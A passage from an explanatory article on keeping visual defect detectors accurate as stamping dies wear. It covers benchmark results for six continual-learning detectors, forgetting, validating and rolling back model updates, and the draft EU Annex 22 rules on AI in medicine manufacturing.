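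- In the colour series, they changed brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% at the first level and by 45% to 50% at the last.
- In the blur series, they blurred the images more at each level, to imitate a camera losing focus.
- In the geometric series, they rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared the images, with rotations of up to 2 degrees at the first level and up to 20 at the last.

Weatherly and Lin trained each detector on about 440 good tiles from the first level, then on good tiles from the second, and so on. After the tenth update, they tested it on good and defective tiles from all ten levels.

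Three of the detectors, DNE, IUF and UCAD, come from earlier research on updating anomaly detectors. PatchCore and EfficientAD are ordinary detectors that the researchers combined with replay, so each update also included 100 good images from earlier levels. The researchers designed the sixth, DINOSaur, themselves. It describes each patch of an image using a network whose parameters never change, and stores patches from good tiles in a separate memory bank for each level. For a new image, it picks the level with the closest average embedding, then compares each patch with stored patches from nearby positions. The largest mismatch is the image's score.

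The table shows AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%, and recall at a fixed threshold.

| Detector | Colour, AUROC | Colour, recall | Blur, AUROC | Blur, recall | Geometric, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSaur | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.1% | 67.6% | 51.9% |
| PatchCore with replay | 83.6% | 53.0% | 83.2% | 68.5% | 50.9% |
| UCAD | 56.6% | 14.1% | 58.2% | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| EfficientAD with replay | 56.5% | 8.0% | 56.6% | 5.1% | 51.0% |
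| IUF | 52.1% | 29.4% | 51.6% | 4.2% | 52.5% |
| DNE | 52.0% | 30.8% | 55.5% | 6.2% | 48.0% |

The three methods designed for updating were barely better than chance. Weatherly and Lin suspect that DNE and IUF need examples of defects in training, which some earlier evaluations provided artificially.

DINOSaur has a large lead over PatchCore on colour, but the separate memory banks may explain only part of it. DINOSaur also uses a newer network to describe the patches, while the researchers gave PatchCore a small, older one.

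Even DINOSaur would be hard to use as it stands. Its overall accuracy on the colour series was 83.6%. If about 43% of the test tiles were defective, as the results of the near-chance methods imply, it also rejected roughly 18% of the good ones. At that rate, the example line would reject about 1,800 good parts a day.

Every detector failed in the geometric series. Weatherly and Lin attribute this to rotation and shearing, which disturb the spatial relations between patches that these detectors rely on. This can't be the whole explanation, because each level's training tiles had the same rotation and shift as its test tiles. The blank margins around rotated pictures may be partly responsible. Weatherly and Lin left out the scores for locating defects in this series because the margins dominated those scores.

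Image edits are also a poor substitute for die wear, because a tile made 45% brighter is still good, while a worn die eventually makes bad parts. The benchmark contains good tiles at every level, so no update includes a defective part as an example of normal. The results therefore apply once a plant has measured its recent parts and found that they meet the specification.

Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle to adapting a model. DINOSaur adapted to a new condition in under 30 seconds on a small computer suitable for the factory floor, whereas measuring a few hundred parts takes hours. Each level's memory bank in DINOSaur took about 7 megabytes.

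### Forgetting the sharp die

Regrinding returns the parts roughly to their earlier appearance, so a model that engineers have adapted to the worn die may fail once the reground die is in use. Researchers call a network's loss of accuracy on old data after training on new data catastrophic forgetting. The bottle model, for example, fell 13 points on its original images after unfiltered retraining.

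Weatherly and Lin measured forgetting as

best earlier score on a level − final score on that level

averaged over the first nine levels. In the colour series, DINOSaur's AUROC on earlier levels did not fall at all, and PatchCore's rose by 4.3 points, so later training had helped with earlier conditions. Low forgetting alone proves little, though. EfficientAD's score rose slightly too, but it had learned almost nothing that it could forget.

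Replay is the simplest remedy, and it should work if the correct decision for a given image is the same whether the die is sharp or worn. It cannot resolve contradictory labels. In the earlier example of burrs seen from above, a 4-pixel band means a good part if the die is sharp and a defective part if it is worn. A model trained on equal numbers of both can do no better than assign each label a 50% probability.

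The plant then needs either a separate model for each state of the die or one model that also receives the die's number and stroke count. DINOSaur's memory banks work like separate models, but the software chooses between them by how the image looks, which is risky for an inspection. If a freshly ground punch chips and leaves a tall burr, the part may look like normal output from a worn die, and the software could compare it with worn-die parts and pass it. Using the plant's log of dies and regrinds to choose the model avoids this, as long as the log is right.

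Separate models need little storage but a lot of validation. Two dies with four cavities each and three stages of wear would require 24 models. Since a model has to catch 59 out of 59 defective parts to show a recall of at least 95%, testing them all would take 1,416 defective parts. A plant would probably do better with a few models that cover broad stages of wear.

### Validating an update on old and new parts

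An engineer should test every update on parts from both the sharp and the worn die, and score the two sets separately. Abbassi and colleagues merged the old and new validation images into one set to prevent forgetting. For the sticks, the merged set had roughly 240 old images and 40 new ones, so it mostly measured performance under the old conditions. The new images also had self-generated labels, of which about one in seven was probably wrong, and a model that classified those mislabeled images correctly would have been marked wrong.

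Measured parts avoid that problem, and the engineer can measure fewer of them by running the new model alongside the old one for a few days. The old model still controls the line, and someone measures the parts on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on six defective parts and the new model is right about all six. If the models were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. The engineer still needs to audit a sample of the parts that both models pass, because both may miss the same burr.

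The threshold also needs checking, because retraining can shift all the scores. Even if the new model separates the parts better, the old threshold may produce quite different numbers of escapes and false rejects.

### Version control and rollback

A plant can undo a bad update only if it has kept the previous version. That version includes the network's parameters, the threshold, the camera and image settings, the list of training images with their labels, and the part revision and die states it covers. Restoring an old network with a new threshold produces an untested combination.

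The software should also record which version of the model classified each part. If an update proves faulty after two days, the example line will have made 20,000 parts under it, and the record shows which ones to recheck. Labels from the faulty version must be removed from the training set, or the next update will learn the same mistakes.

Rolling back the model is safe only if the old version still fits the current parts. If the drawing has changed, rolling back would restore the old scratch limit. But if the die has been reground, the version from the start of the previous cycle may be the right one to restore.

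### The draft European rules for medicines

Drug manufacturing has stricter change control. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a body of medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission have drafted a new annex on AI, *Annex 22*, for the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical tasks, it allows only static models, whose parameters stay fixed during use, so manufacturers should not use continuously learning models.

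The annex was not yet final in autumn 2026. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the European Medicines Agency expected a final text by the end of 2026. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency held a workshop with experts in the summer and is reassessing the exclusion of adaptive models.

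The current draft would still let a manufacturer retrain a model offline and release it as a new fixed version. If the model, the process or the objects being inspected change, the manufacturer must evaluate whether to retest and justify any decision not to. A similar rule in a press shop would cover a new coating or a revised bracket, but it might not cover die wear, which happens without anyone making a change. The draft addresses that kind of change with a separate requirement to monitor drift in the input data.

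The draft also requires test labels with "a very high degree of correctness" and test data that was not used in training. A validation set with self-generated labels would not qualify.
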